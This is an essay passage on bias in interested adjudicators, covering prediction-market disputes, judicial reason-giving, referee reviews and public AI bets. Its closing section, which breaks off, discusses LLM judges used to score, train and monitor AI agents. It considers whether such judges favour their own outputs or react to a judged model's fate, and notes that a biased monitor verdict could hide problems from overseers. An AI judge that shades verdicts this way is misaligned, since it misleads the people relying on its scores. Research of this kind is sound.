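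By a rough calculation, self-selection could explain 21 points of the 52-point gap, leaving 31 unexplained. Suppose studies detect a real effect 80 percent of the time, a common target, and report an effect 5 percent of the time when there is none. If about half of the hypotheses in registered reports are true, 44 percent of the results should be positive, which is what Scheel and colleagues found. If 80 percent of the hypotheses in ordinary papers are true, honest reporting would produce 65 percent positive results, 21 points more than in registered reports.

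Under these assumptions, only 80 percent of the results in ordinary papers would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. To reach 96 percent honestly, psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run studies that almost never miss a real effect. Self-selection can explain the low rate for registered reports, but it can't easily explain the high rate for ordinary papers.

Scheel and colleagues thought it plausible that registered reports reduce the selective publication of positive results, false positives, or both. Their comparison can't show how much of the change comes from restraining authors and how much from restraining editors. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a smaller gap when they looked at all preregistered papers, 64 percent of which reported positive results, compared with 79 percent of ordinary papers. In most preregistered studies, the authors file a plan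 but the journal doesn't promise to publish the results, so that promise may matter. The two research teams also selected and counted results differently. To measure the effect properly, a journal would have to assign submitted studies to one format or the other at random.

### A suit without a definition

Prediction markets publish their rules before anyone bets, but the rules may not cover a question that bettors later dispute. In 2025, Polymarket asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who usually wears military-style clothes, would be photographed or filmed wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30. The rules didn't define "suit". In late June, he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be made of the same fabric but were less traditional in shape than a classic Western suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*.

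Both sides had reasonable arguments. Bankless (2025) reported that Derek Guy, a well-known menswear writer, concluded that the outfit met the strict technical definition of a suit. Those who had bet on No replied that the jacket was too stylised and that Zelenskyy wore no tie. According to DL News, they also pointed out that he had worn a similar outfit in May, which UMA's voters had decided wasn't a suit.

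The first proposed answer was Yes, but someone disputed it, and the voters eventually chose No. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that one vote went 93 percent for No and 5 percent for Yes. The May ruling may explain the wide margin. Following precedent also limits discretion, since a voter who must treat similar outfits alike can't change the definition to suit a new bet. But the precedent wasn't in the market's rules, and Polymarket Guide suggests that many who argued for Yes were newcomers who didn't know about it. The precedent also gave voters who had ruled on the May outfit a reason to defend their earlier decision.

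### A sale disclosed a day late

The second dispute was about Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin. Under Polymarket's rules, the market would resolve to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by the end of May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31.

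While trading was still open, the price of a Yes share rose to 81 cents. Polymarket then added a note to the rules, which DeFi Rate quotes: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell almost to zero. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6 percent of the voting power then went to No. One trader had paid about $35,000 for nearly 50,000 Yes shares, and another claimed to have lost $500,000.

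The note had some justification. The rules listed the company's own information, blockchain data and credible news reports as the evidence that would settle the question, and Polymarket said that none of these had confirmed a sale by the deadline. Without a cut-off for evidence, a No could never be final, because a sale might come to light months later. But under the rules, the outcome depended on when the company sold, not when people found out, and if only evidence from before the deadline counted, Polymarket had little reason to keep trading open on June 1.

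Polymarket's documentation forbids clarifications that change the "fundamental intent" of a question, but Polymarket also decides what a clarification may say. The trader who lost $500,000 suspected, mainly because of the timing, that insiders had profited. Even if no insider profited, Polymarket chose between two readings after it knew which side each would favour, which is what precommitment should prevent. The vote doesn't show how UMA's voters would have read the original rules, because Polymarket had already settled the question in its note.

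Better wording could have settled both disputes, though each version leaves something open.

| Market | Possible wording | Answer | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suit | A jacket and trousers made of the same fabric, with or without a tie | Yes, if the fabrics matched | Whether a military uniform or a tracksuit counts |
| Suit | A matching jacket and trousers worn with a tie | No | Whether a photograph that shows only the jacket is enough |
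| Suit | An outfit that two of three named news agencies call a suit by July 7 | Depends on their reports | Whether "suit-style jacket" counts |
| Bitcoin sale | A sale by May 31 that the company discloses by June 30 | Yes | Which date applies if a filing covers sales from May 29 to June 2 |
| Bitcoin sale | A sale that the company publicly confirms by May 31 | No | Whether a hint from an executive is confirmation |

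Under the last version, the company could also decide the result by choosing when to publish, and anyone who knew its plans could bet on them.

Locking an incomplete rule leaves discretion with whoever interprets it. After the bitcoin dispute, the research arm of Galaxy, a cryptocurrency firm, proposed that platforms lock a market's criteria when they list it. That would have stopped Polymarket from adding its note, but UMA's voters, some of whom may have bet on the outcome, would then have decided whether a late disclosure counted.

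### When the rules don't fit the case

Strict rules can produce bad rulings because the people who write them can't foresee every case. If Zelenskyy had worn a matching military uniform, the first suit definition in the table would have required a Yes that hardly any bettor would have accepted.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on who would use the discretion. Suppose a fixed rule gives the wrong answer in 6 percent of cases. A neutral judge who can depart from it might be wrong in 3 percent, and a judge with a stake in 12 percent. Strict rules are most useful when the judge has a large stake and the cases are predictable, such as disputes over whether a price rose, and least useful when cases vary a lot and a neutral person is available to decide them.

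Institutions can also commit in advance to a procedure or a person instead of a complete set of criteria. The suit market's rules could have said that a named menswear expert, who had no bets in the market, would settle any doubt about the outfit. The expert would have used discretion, but the bettors would have accepted that person before anyone knew what Zelenskyy would wear. A market could also promise to refund everyone if its rules don't cover what happened, though bettors who expected to lose would have a reason to argue that the rules were unclear.

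A platform could set a deadline for clarifying the rules, such as the end of the period the market covers. After that, only an outsider could interpret them. Applying a new clarification only to later bets would be difficult, because shares bought before and after it are identical and trade at the same price. The platform would probably have to close the old market and open another.

The people who design the procedure may have a stake too. In another experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let a third person choose whether an adviser would see the ball or the commission first. Those whose pay depended on the client doing well chose the ball first more often than those whose pay depended on the adviser doing well. They apparently understood the order's effect and used it to their advantage. So it is safer to have a market's rules written by a platform that takes no side in it than by a committee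 of traders.

Someone must also decide when a case is unusual enough to go to the neutral decider. An interested judge who makes that decision can avoid an unwelcome rule by calling the case exceptional. The twelve-vote threshold in the credit default swap committees reduced this problem because any four of the fifteen members could force an outside review without persuading the others that the case was exceptional.

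## Does having to write reasons reduce bias?

Even detailed rules leave adjudicators some discretion, so many institutions also require them to explain their rulings in writing. Lawyers have long thought that this disciplines judges. An argument that seems sound can turn out to be weak when written down, and American judges say they sometimes abandon a ruling because "it just won't write". On this view, a judge who wants one side to win may discover while writing that the law doesn't support that side.

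A duty to give reasons could also leave rulings just as biased but better argued, because a judge who has to defend a preferred conclusion may look harder for arguments in its favour. Participants in Norton, Vandello and Darley's hiring experiments similarly found respectable reasons for biased choices.

### Writing the reasons first

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested the first prediction on sitting Chinese judges. The details here come from an early version in Liu's thesis, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016). The 145 judges, all from Zhejiang province, were attending a training course. They read about a case in which three men robbed a woman, Ms Long, in her car. To get her wallet back, she chased their motorcycle and hit it, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone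 too far, which would be manslaughter.

Some judges also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the stolen money came from a bribe she had solicited that day. The bribery was a matter for a separate trial and had no bearing on self-defence, but it gave the judges a reason to dislike her. Some of the judges could decide at once, some had to write their reasons first, and others had to wait a minute before deciding.

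| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | Gap in sentences | Gap in conviction rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide at once | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years | 15 points |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years | −3 points |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years | 14 points |

The bribe added more than a year to the average sentence when judges decided immediately, but only about four months when they wrote their reasons first. To check that writing didn't just make judges treat everyone alike, Liu gave them a second case, about a worker who stole from his colleagues. Some judges learned that the worker had recently served time for theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence. Learning this added about a year whether or not the judges wrote reasons first, so writing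 apparently weakened only the influence of the irrelevant bribe.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The groups that decided at once had only 24 and 27 judges. The sentencing gap was smaller among judges who wrote reasons, but the reduction was significant only at the 10 percent level. None of the gaps in conviction rates was significant.

The one-minute wait reduced the gap in sentences as much as writing did, so the benefit may come from thinking longer. Judges who decided at once took about three and a half minutes on average, and those who wrote reasons took more than five. Writing may add less for a judge who has already had weeks to think about a real case.

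Writing reasons before the verdict also seems to matter. In another experiment in the thesis, all the judges wrote reasons, but only some wrote them before giving a verdict. In the case they decided, a poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had hit and injured someone, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 ordered him to pay in full, compared with 14 of 44 who gave their verdict first. Those who wrote first were also less confident (56 percent, compared with 69 percent), which suggests that some had argued themselves out of their first reaction.

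*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments on cases where a formal rule conflicts with fairness. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, writing reasons pushed decisions towards the formal rule. A duty to give reasons might therefore restrain a judge who wants to bend a rule for a friend, but it would do little if the strict rule favoured the friend. Stricter rulings are also not always less biased. For example, ordering a poor man to pay in full is less biased only if the law leaves no room for sympathy.

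None of Liu's judges had a stake, either. Writing reasons may weaken a judge's passing dislike of a stranger, but a judge who owns shares in the defendant still has that stake afterward. The closest evidence on people with a side to defend comes from the Texas lawsuit experiments, where students became much less biased after listing the weaknesses of their own case. This suggests requiring judges to write out the best argument for the side they are about to rule against, since a biased judge would give reasons for the winner anyway.

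### When someone else writes the reasons

Many judges decide a case and then have a law clerk draft the opinion. Liu (2018) tested a version of this practice and found that having someone else write the reasons reinforced the judges' biases. One likely explanation is that an assistant who already knows the result looks for arguments that support it, and the judge then reads a persuasive case for what he or she already believed.

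A court in Shenzhen uses a large language model to draft judges' reasons. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment (Liu and Li, 2025, *How do judges use large language models?*). Liu and Li expected this to amplify judges' errors and biases, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence. Zheng (2026) reports that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities will introduce the system. Courts could reverse the order by having the model draft an opinion for each side before the judge decides.

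### What the reasons leave out

Other experiments support the second prediction. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, again found that irrelevant facts influenced Chinese judges. They then examined how the judges justified the results. The judges interpreted vague standards and legal concepts to suit the outcome, stretched or narrowed the range of cases a law covered, accepted or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

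Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* describes a case in which a landlord delayed the day a tenant could move in. Judges awarded the tenant more compensation when the file described the landlord as a person of poor moral character. A judge who disliked the landlord could leave that out of the opinion and write that the landlord should have foreseen the tenant's hotel bill, which is a legitimate legal argument and may be correct.

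American judges also gave reasons that left out what had influenced their decisions. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a weak precedent favoured him. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by up to 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and legal policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

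Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found nearly the reverse in China, where judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling. Precedent significantly influenced the judges, who typically read earlier cases before the statutes and spent more time on them, but they rarely mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Judges in both countries seem to have written the kind of reasons their legal system accepts, whatever had influenced them.

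These findings are compatible with Liu's. In the case of Ms Long, writing reasons before deciding reduced the average effect of the bribe but may not have removed it, and a judge can express any remaining bias in ordinary legal terms. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because Spamann and Kloehn asked for reasons only after the judges had reached a verdict, when writing could no longer change it.

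Limiting the kinds of reasons judges can rely on may reduce bias more than just requiring them to give reasons. Katz asked 339 legal practitioners to interpret ambiguous rules, such as whether leaving containers of drinking water outdoors is "littering". Some read that the water was for hikers and others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy influenced the practitioners in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons didn't mention the fact that caused it. It influenced them less when Katz told them to follow the plain meaning of the words than when they had to consider what the drafters intended or which policy was best. Guesses about intentions and policy give a biased reader more arguments to choose from.

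Judges don't always reason their way to the conclusion they would like. Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, tested 253 sitting judges who were as divided as the public over issues such as climate change and marijuana. Members of the public read statutes in ways that suited their own values, but the judges did not. Legal training may protect judges better against political sympathies than against a dislike of the person in front of them.

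### Who will read them?

The effect of giving reasons also depends on who will read them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of research on people who expect to justify their judgements to others. Such people think more even-handedly if they form their opinion after learning that they will have to justify it, don't know what the audience thinks, and expect more questions about how they decided than about the result.

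Someone who knows what the audience wants can save effort by agreeing with it, and someone who has already taken a position will tend to defend it. Someone who doesn't know what the audience wants and hasn't taken a position is safest considering objections from all sides. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" do.

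Some evidence suggests that these benefits extend to professionals. In an experiment described by Utrecht University, professional regulators had to make a judgement from conflicting and incomplete information. Those who felt accountable remembered the information more accurately and didn't give extra weight to what they had read last.

The condition about process is less certain than the other two. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine laboratory experiments with 1,080 participants and found no overall advantage to judging people on either their process or their results. Judging process worked better for simple tasks, and judging results worked better for complex ones. The experiments measured how well people did tasks such as forecasting, not how biased they were. Courts usually have to judge process anyway, because few rulings have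 a known right answer.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) gives another reason to doubt that the laboratory results carry over to institutions. Volunteers usually don't know what their evaluators consider a good procedure, so they have to think carefully. Employees often know exactly what their managers want to see and can supply it without much thought. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) also reports the worry that checks on process can turn into bureaucratic ritual. A judge who knows that an appeals court looks for a paragraph on each legal factor can write those paragraphs after choosing the winner.

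Courts meet the three conditions fairly well. A trial judge knows from the start that an appeals court may read the opinion. If that court picks its panel at random, the judge can't tailor the opinion to particular readers. But a judge who has already ruled on an early motion in the case, or announced the verdict before writing the opinion, has a position to defend.

Requiring written reasons probably does less to reduce bias in arbitration. Many awards are confidential, so their main readers are the parties, and an arbitrator knows what the party that appointed them hopes to read. The International Chamber of Commerce's court checks draft awards, which adds a neutral reader, but the arbitrators have normally reached their decision by then.

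Journal reviewers usually don't know what the editor they write for thinks of the paper. This is close to ideal for reducing bias, unless the editor hints at an opinion in the invitation. Journals could improve the process by asking reviewers to write their assessment of the methods before choosing between acceptance and rejection.

### Publishing reasons and publishing debates

Publication adds many more readers, but a large audience doesn't necessarily make adjudicators more careful. In another experiment in Liu's thesis, judges ruled on an insurance claim for a man who had died doing something heroic but reckless. Some of them learned that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously. Sixteen of these 25 judges awarded full compensation, as did 18 of the 29 others, almost the same proportion. This was a weak test of publicity because students who didn't know a judge's name couldn't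 affect that judge's reputation.

In a larger test, five Elsevier journals began publishing their reviewers' reports. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) studied 18,525 reviews from before and during the trial. Publication did not significantly change reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations or the time they took, and the study gives little reason to think it made reviewers fairer. Only 8.1 percent of reviewers agreed to have their names published with their reports, so publication may have been harmless because most stayed anonymous. As with figure skating's anonymous marks, outsiders can't check an anonymous reviewer's record.

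The US central bank went further and published transcripts of its internal debates. Members of its interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that the bank had kept these transcripts, and it agreed to release them after a delay of several years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the change. They expected it to affect newer members most, because those members had more of a reputation to build. Newer members came to meetings better prepared but also became more inclined to conform. The study's measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more. Conformity could be more serious on a small panel of judges, where one member's doubts may be the only challenge to a colleague with a stake in the outcome.

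Most courts avoid this problem by publishing their opinions and keeping the judges' discussions private. Judges can then test weak arguments on one another without embarrassment, and outsiders can still check the published reasons against the law and the evidence. That check is useful even if the reasons are rationalisations. In the bitcoin dispute, for example, traders could compare Polymarket's explanation with the market's original rules.

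Written reasons also make it harder to treat similar cases differently. A judge who writes that a landlord should have foreseen a tenant's hotel bill will have trouble ruling the opposite when the next tenant sues a landlord the judge likes. Readers can't detect this kind of bias from one opinion, because its argument may be sound in isolation. Liu and Li could detect it only because they compared rulings on cases that were identical except for the landlord's character.

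## Do judges correct their own wrong rulings?

Self-correction means that an adjudicator reverses their own ruling after someone shows them an error in it. Someone who finds a mistake in a ruling often has to raise it with the person who made the ruling. For example, a football referee watches a replay of their own penalty decision, a trial judge hears a request to reconsider, and an editor reads an author's complaint about a rejection.

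A judge who had no stake when a case began gains one by ruling on it. Reversing the ruling means admitting a mistake, perhaps in front of a crowd or an employer, and may encourage people to challenge the judge's other rulings. The judge has also found one side's arguments convincing, and people tend to defend positions they have taken. The Supreme Court worried about this with Chief Justice Castille, who helped to reinstate a death sentence he had once sought as a prosecutor. But the original judge knows the case better than a newcomer and can fix a simple mistake in minutes.

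### Referees at the monitor

In English football's top division, a video assistant referee watches replays during the match. According to the Premier League, if the assistant thinks the referee has made a "clear and obvious error" on a subjective matter, such as whether a tackle was a foul, the assistant recommends that the referee watch the replay on a monitor beside the pitch. The referee then decides whether to change the call.

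Premier League referees nearly always change their decision when they review it on the pitchside monitor. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) examined reports on all 1,520 matches from the 2021/22 season to 2024/25 and found 250 monitor reviews. In five of them, the referee had missed the incident. In the other 245, referees reversed their decision 233 times, or 95 percent. Sky Sports' *Do Premier League referees ever overrule the VAR?* put the count at 54 out of 55 partway through the 2023/24 season.

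These figures depend partly on which calls the video assistants send back, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that referees readily admit mistakes. An earlier study by Spitz and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues, covered 2,195 matches in thirteen countries. Video assistants checked 9,732 incidents and sent only 795 to the monitor, about one in twelve. A referee at the monitor is therefore reviewing a call that a colleague has already judged probably wrong.

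Suppose a referee corrects 90 percent of their errors and wrongly changes 10 percent of their correct calls. If 95 of every 100 calls sent to the monitor are wrong, the referee will overturn 86 of them. If only 50 are wrong, the referee will overturn 50. The overturn rates differ even though the referee is equally willing to admit a mistake in both cases.

A high rate can also mean that referees defer to their colleagues. In the first months of the 2022/23 season, an independent panel counted 48 incidents involving the video assistants. It judged that 42 ended in the right decision and that the video system overturned a correct call in the other six (TNT Sports' *VAR has made six incorrect interventions in Premier League this season*). A referee who refused only the wrong advice would therefore have refused about one time in eight, but real referees refuse about one time in twenty. The comparison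 is rough, because some of the panel's cases may have been factual matters that never went to the monitor.

An adviser's rank may also affect whether a referee corrects a ruling. Walker and colleagues cite a study of the top Dutch league in which referees were more likely to dismiss advice from younger, less experienced and lower-ranked video assistants. The referees may have been deferring to senior colleagues, but these assistants also recommended more reviews, so more of their advice may have been wrong.

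After reviewing their calls on the monitor, Premier League referees kept 9 of 148 about the home team and 3 of 97 about the away team. Walker and colleagues suggest that the home crowd near the monitor may have influenced them. But the difference is not statistically significant, and keeping a call about the home team doesn't always help it, since the call may be a penalty against one of its players.

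The video monitor probably makes it easier for referees to admit a mistake, because it gives them new evidence. A referee who missed a shirt pull from thirty metres away can reverse the call without admitting to poor judgement. But *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* notes that slow motion can change how people perceive a player's intentions, so a referee who reviews a correct call in slow motion may wrongly reverse it.

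### When a machine decides

In Major League Baseball's 2026 challenge system, umpires have no say in whether their ball and strike calls are corrected. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and a camera-based tracking system decides whether the call was right. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*.

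Players challenged 10,557 calls in the first regular season, and the system overturned 5,686 of them, or 54 percent. Catchers won 59 percent of their challenges, batters 49 percent and pitchers 40 percent (Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). J.T. Realmuto, a Philadelphia catcher, won 81 percent. They all challenged the same umpires, so the differences come mostly from how well they chose which calls to challenge.

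Their choices also depended on the state of the game. These figures from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* cover the season up to June.

| Situation | Challenges | Calls overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First inning, both challenges left | 407 | 60% |
| Ninth inning, both challenges left | 300 | 36% |
| First pitch to a batter | 967 | 59% |
| Three balls and two strikes | 410 | 38% |

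Umpires probably don't become so much more accurate by the ninth inning, which is normally the last. A team with unused challenges then has little reason to save them, so its players challenge calls even when they aren't sure the umpire was wrong. With three balls and two strikes, the next ball or strike ends the batter's turn, so a call is worth challenging even if the player is probably wrong.

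The baseball umpires didn't decide whether to reverse their calls, so the 54 percent can't show that they are less willing to admit mistakes than football referees, who reverse 95 percent of the calls they review. Removing umpires from the decision works because the strike zone has a precise definition that cameras can measure, but cameras can't measure whether a tackle was reckless.

Since 2015 the NBA, the American basketball league, has published reports on the officiating in the last two minutes of close games. They say which decisions were wrong, including fouls the referees missed. They also list correct calls, so they are a better guide to how often referees err than challenges that players have picked. But league staff make the assessments, so a published error is an admission by the referees' employer, not by the referees. The result of the game also stands, and it is easier for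 the league to admit a mistake when it doesn't have to take a win away from a team.

### Courts and journals

A party that loses a civil case in an American federal court has 28 days after the judgment to ask the same judge to change it, and can also appeal to other judges. Asking the same judge is quicker and cheaper, and it suits errors such as a miscalculated award or an overlooked document. It seems less promising when the judge would have to admit to bias. In the Massey case, Justice Benjamin refused every request to step aside, and Hugh Caperton succeeded only when he took the question to another court.

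One case can't show how often judges refuse to reconsider, and the federal courts' regular statistics cover the outcomes of appeals but not of motions to reconsider. Comparing the two success rates would be misleading even if both were available. A litigant who persuades the original judge doesn't need to appeal, so the errors that reach appeals courts are mostly ones the trial judge missed or wouldn't admit, and those courts also review many correct rulings. Judges also grant reconsideration only on narrow grounds, such as new evidence or a clear error of law, and appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions of fact. A low success rate for either motions or appeals could reflect those rules rather than stubbornness.

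A fairer test would randomly assign requests for reconsideration to the original judge or to a colleague in the same court, with the same file and the same legal standard. If the colleagues granted 15 percent and the original judges 8 percent, the gap would suggest that judges are less willing to change a ruling they made themselves. Researchers would still have to check whether the colleagues' extra reversals were right, because the colleagues would know less about the case.

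Some federal judges who had heard cases while owning a party's stock agreed to notify the parties, and left someone else to decide whether to reopen the cases. Notifying the parties requires less of a judge than correcting the ruling, because the judge has to admit to a conflict of interest but doesn't have to say that the ruling was wrong.

Journal editors can also have a stake in defending earlier decisions. An editor who rejected a paper may also handle the author's appeal, and an editor who retracts a paper has to tell readers that the journal published something unreliable. The Committee on Publication Ethics advises editors to consider retraction when they have clear evidence that a paper's findings are unreliable. Counting retractions doesn't show how willing editors are to follow this advice, because a journal with many retractions may have published more bad papers or just investigated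 more complaints. A journal could learn more about whether editors correct their mistakes by giving a sample of appeals to a second editor who doesn't know what the first one decided.

### A victory declared too early

Public bets sometimes leave a fuller record of how an interested judge behaved. In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image-generating AI would learn to follow complicated descriptions by June 2025. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reprints the terms. An AI model would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one picture was right "in every particular." If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

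Three months later, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. He counted three successes: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. The pictures showed robots in place of people, which the terms allowed. Commenters objected that the pictures weren't quite right, and the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised the bet. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander mostly stood by his claim. He disclosed there that he had shown readers four of the ten pictures Google sent for each description, but said the other six didn't change much.

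Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labeling company for AI developers, then asked other people to compare the pictures with the descriptions. Most thought only one or two of the five had succeeded. Alexander later wrote that the graders accepted only the cat. The "bell" looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. In *Open Thread 245*, Alexander withdrew his claim and apologised to Vitor. He also added the error, dated October 8, 2022, to *Mistakes*, a public list he keeps to help readers judge his credibility.

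Alexander was more careful after that. In January 2024, Chen ruled in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that newer models still fell short. Late that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3, a newer Google model, four out of five. Alexander scored pictures from the same model at three, enough to win, but he didn't claim the money. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, failed, and waited. In June 2025, pictures from ChatGPT 4o met all five descriptions, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern still had to use some judgement, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

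The written terms, a named opponent and pictures that anyone could inspect let other people demonstrate the first mistake, though they did not prevent it. Without a threshold of three, Alexander could have replied, truthfully, that the pictures were impressive. His reputation gave him a reason to hold out, since he had told sceptical readers that they were wrong about AI, but also a reason to concede, since he had promised to admit serious errors. By his own account, he agreed to wait "rather than embarrass myself further", so once Chen had the graders' verdict, conceding was probably also the best way to protect his reputation.

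### An economist marks the exam

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, also agreed to judge his own bet. ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics exam, and he doubted that AI would improve quickly. In January 2023, he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. Under the terms Caplan set out in *AI Bet!*, he would grade the exams himself, on the same scale he used for students. If Barnett thought an exam or a grade was unfair, he could appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who could replace the exam with an earlier one. Tabarrok is Caplan's colleague, so he was not entirely independent either.

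Caplan had a perfect betting record to protect as well as $500 (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, The Guardian, 2023).

Three months later, a reader gave the same exam to a newer model, GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 points out of 100, "to my surprise and no small dismay". An A required 60. He published every answer with his marks and explanations. He gave 3 out of 10 for a muddled answer about licensing car mechanics, and considered taking two more points off elsewhere until he noticed that the question hadn't asked for the missing material. To avoid giving an A, he would have had to take off 14 more points, and readers could have checked his marking against the published answers.

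Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam. He then tested it on an exam it had not seen and published the result in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). The model scored 74 out of 90, another A.

Barnett, who had the opposite stake, gave the first exam to GPT-4 himself and tried to imitate Caplan's strict marking. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he reached the same grade but thought the margin wasn't huge. Bias is less likely to explain a result when two people with opposing interests agree on it.

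Still, Caplan corrected his forecast rather than his earlier grade, which makes this a weaker example of self-correction. The earlier D was for different answers by an older model. The new grades also didn't make him pay the $500, since the bet had almost six years left and he refused to concede because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning.

### The same judge or a new one?

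These two stories are poor evidence of what interested judges usually do. They are well known partly because both men published results they disliked. Someone who ignores a failed prediction, or never agrees to clear terms, leaves much less of a record. The sums were also small, and both men earn their readers' respect by admitting mistakes. A referee or an arbitrator may not. Alexander's list of mistakes is also selective, because he decides what goes on it. In one entry he acknowledges that some readers he trusts think he got more wrong than he has admitted.

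The stories suggest that self-review is likely to fail when the judge has to interpret unclear evidence. Caplan only had to add up marks and compare the total with a number he had published in advance. Alexander had to decide whether a blurry object was a bell, and he saw the bell he needed to win his bet. He changed his ruling only after people without a stake had looked at the same pictures.

A second judge can also have a stake, or know less about the case. The colleague who reviews a football referee's decision may want to avoid embarrassing the referee, and a newcomer to a long lawsuit may miss something the first judge understood. One way to use the first judge's knowledge is to let that judge correct the ruling or explain in writing why it should stand. If the losing side still objects, a second judge then decides. The explanation could mislead the second judge, so it would be safer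 for the second judge to form a provisional view before reading it. The proposed reviewer for Polymarket disputes would also be someone other than the voters who made the ruling.

A football league could test how much it matters who reviews a call. In a random half of monitor reviews, a referee who hadn't made the original call would decide from the same replays. The league would also need to include some calls that the video assistant thought were right, without telling either referee which ones. An outside panel could then count how many errors each group corrected and how many correct calls each group overturned. This would be too disruptive during matches, but the league could run it on recordings soon after the final whistle, before the referees had heard other people's opinions of the calls.

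## Can an AI judge have a stake, and does it change its verdicts?

Bryan Caplan marked GPT-4's exams himself, but AI developers need far more marking than people can do. They give much of it to LLM judges, which are large language models that score or compare answers, often those of other models. LLM judges are also much cheaper than people. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid about $78 for two LLM judges to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

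In testing, the verdicts of LLM judges help decide how a model ranks against its rivals and whether it counts as safe. In training, they can serve as the reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, and they can also decide which examples it learns from. In monitoring, a judge reads the record of an AI agent's actions and flags anything suspicious for a person to check. A biased verdict in training can shape the next model, and one in monitoring can hide a problem from the people who could fix it.

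### What could count as a stake?

An LLM judge earns no fee and owns no shares, and it is an open question whether it has interests at all. Here, an LLM judge's "stake" means a fact that is unrelated to the quality of an answer but would give a human judge a reason to favour one side. Researchers can vary such a fact and check whether the verdicts change, without settling whether the LLM has interests.

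| Possible stake | Example | Human parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's own output | A model compares its own answer with a rival's | An editor handles their own paper |
| A relative's output | A model scores a smaller model from the same family | A skating judge scores a compatriot |
| Its developer's products | A company's model ranks that company's chatbot against a competitor's | A judge owns shares in one of the parties |
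| The fate of the model it judges | A low score will get the other model shut down | A teacher knows that a failing grade will expel the student |
| Its own future | The verdict will help to train the judge's next version | Federal judges rule on judges' pay |

Most of the evidence concerns judges' own outputs and what happens to the models they judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate a judge's favour towards its own answers from its favour towards answers from related models. None of the experiments below isolates favour towards a developer's products.

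LLM judges react to irrelevant details that involve no stake, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that a stake changed it. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions and added labels such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:", or a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. The judges' scores changed even though the answers stayed the same, with especially large penalties for the unflattering cues. A good experiment on stakes therefore needs a comparison in which the judge reads a similar amount of extra text without the stake.

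### Do judges favour their own answers?

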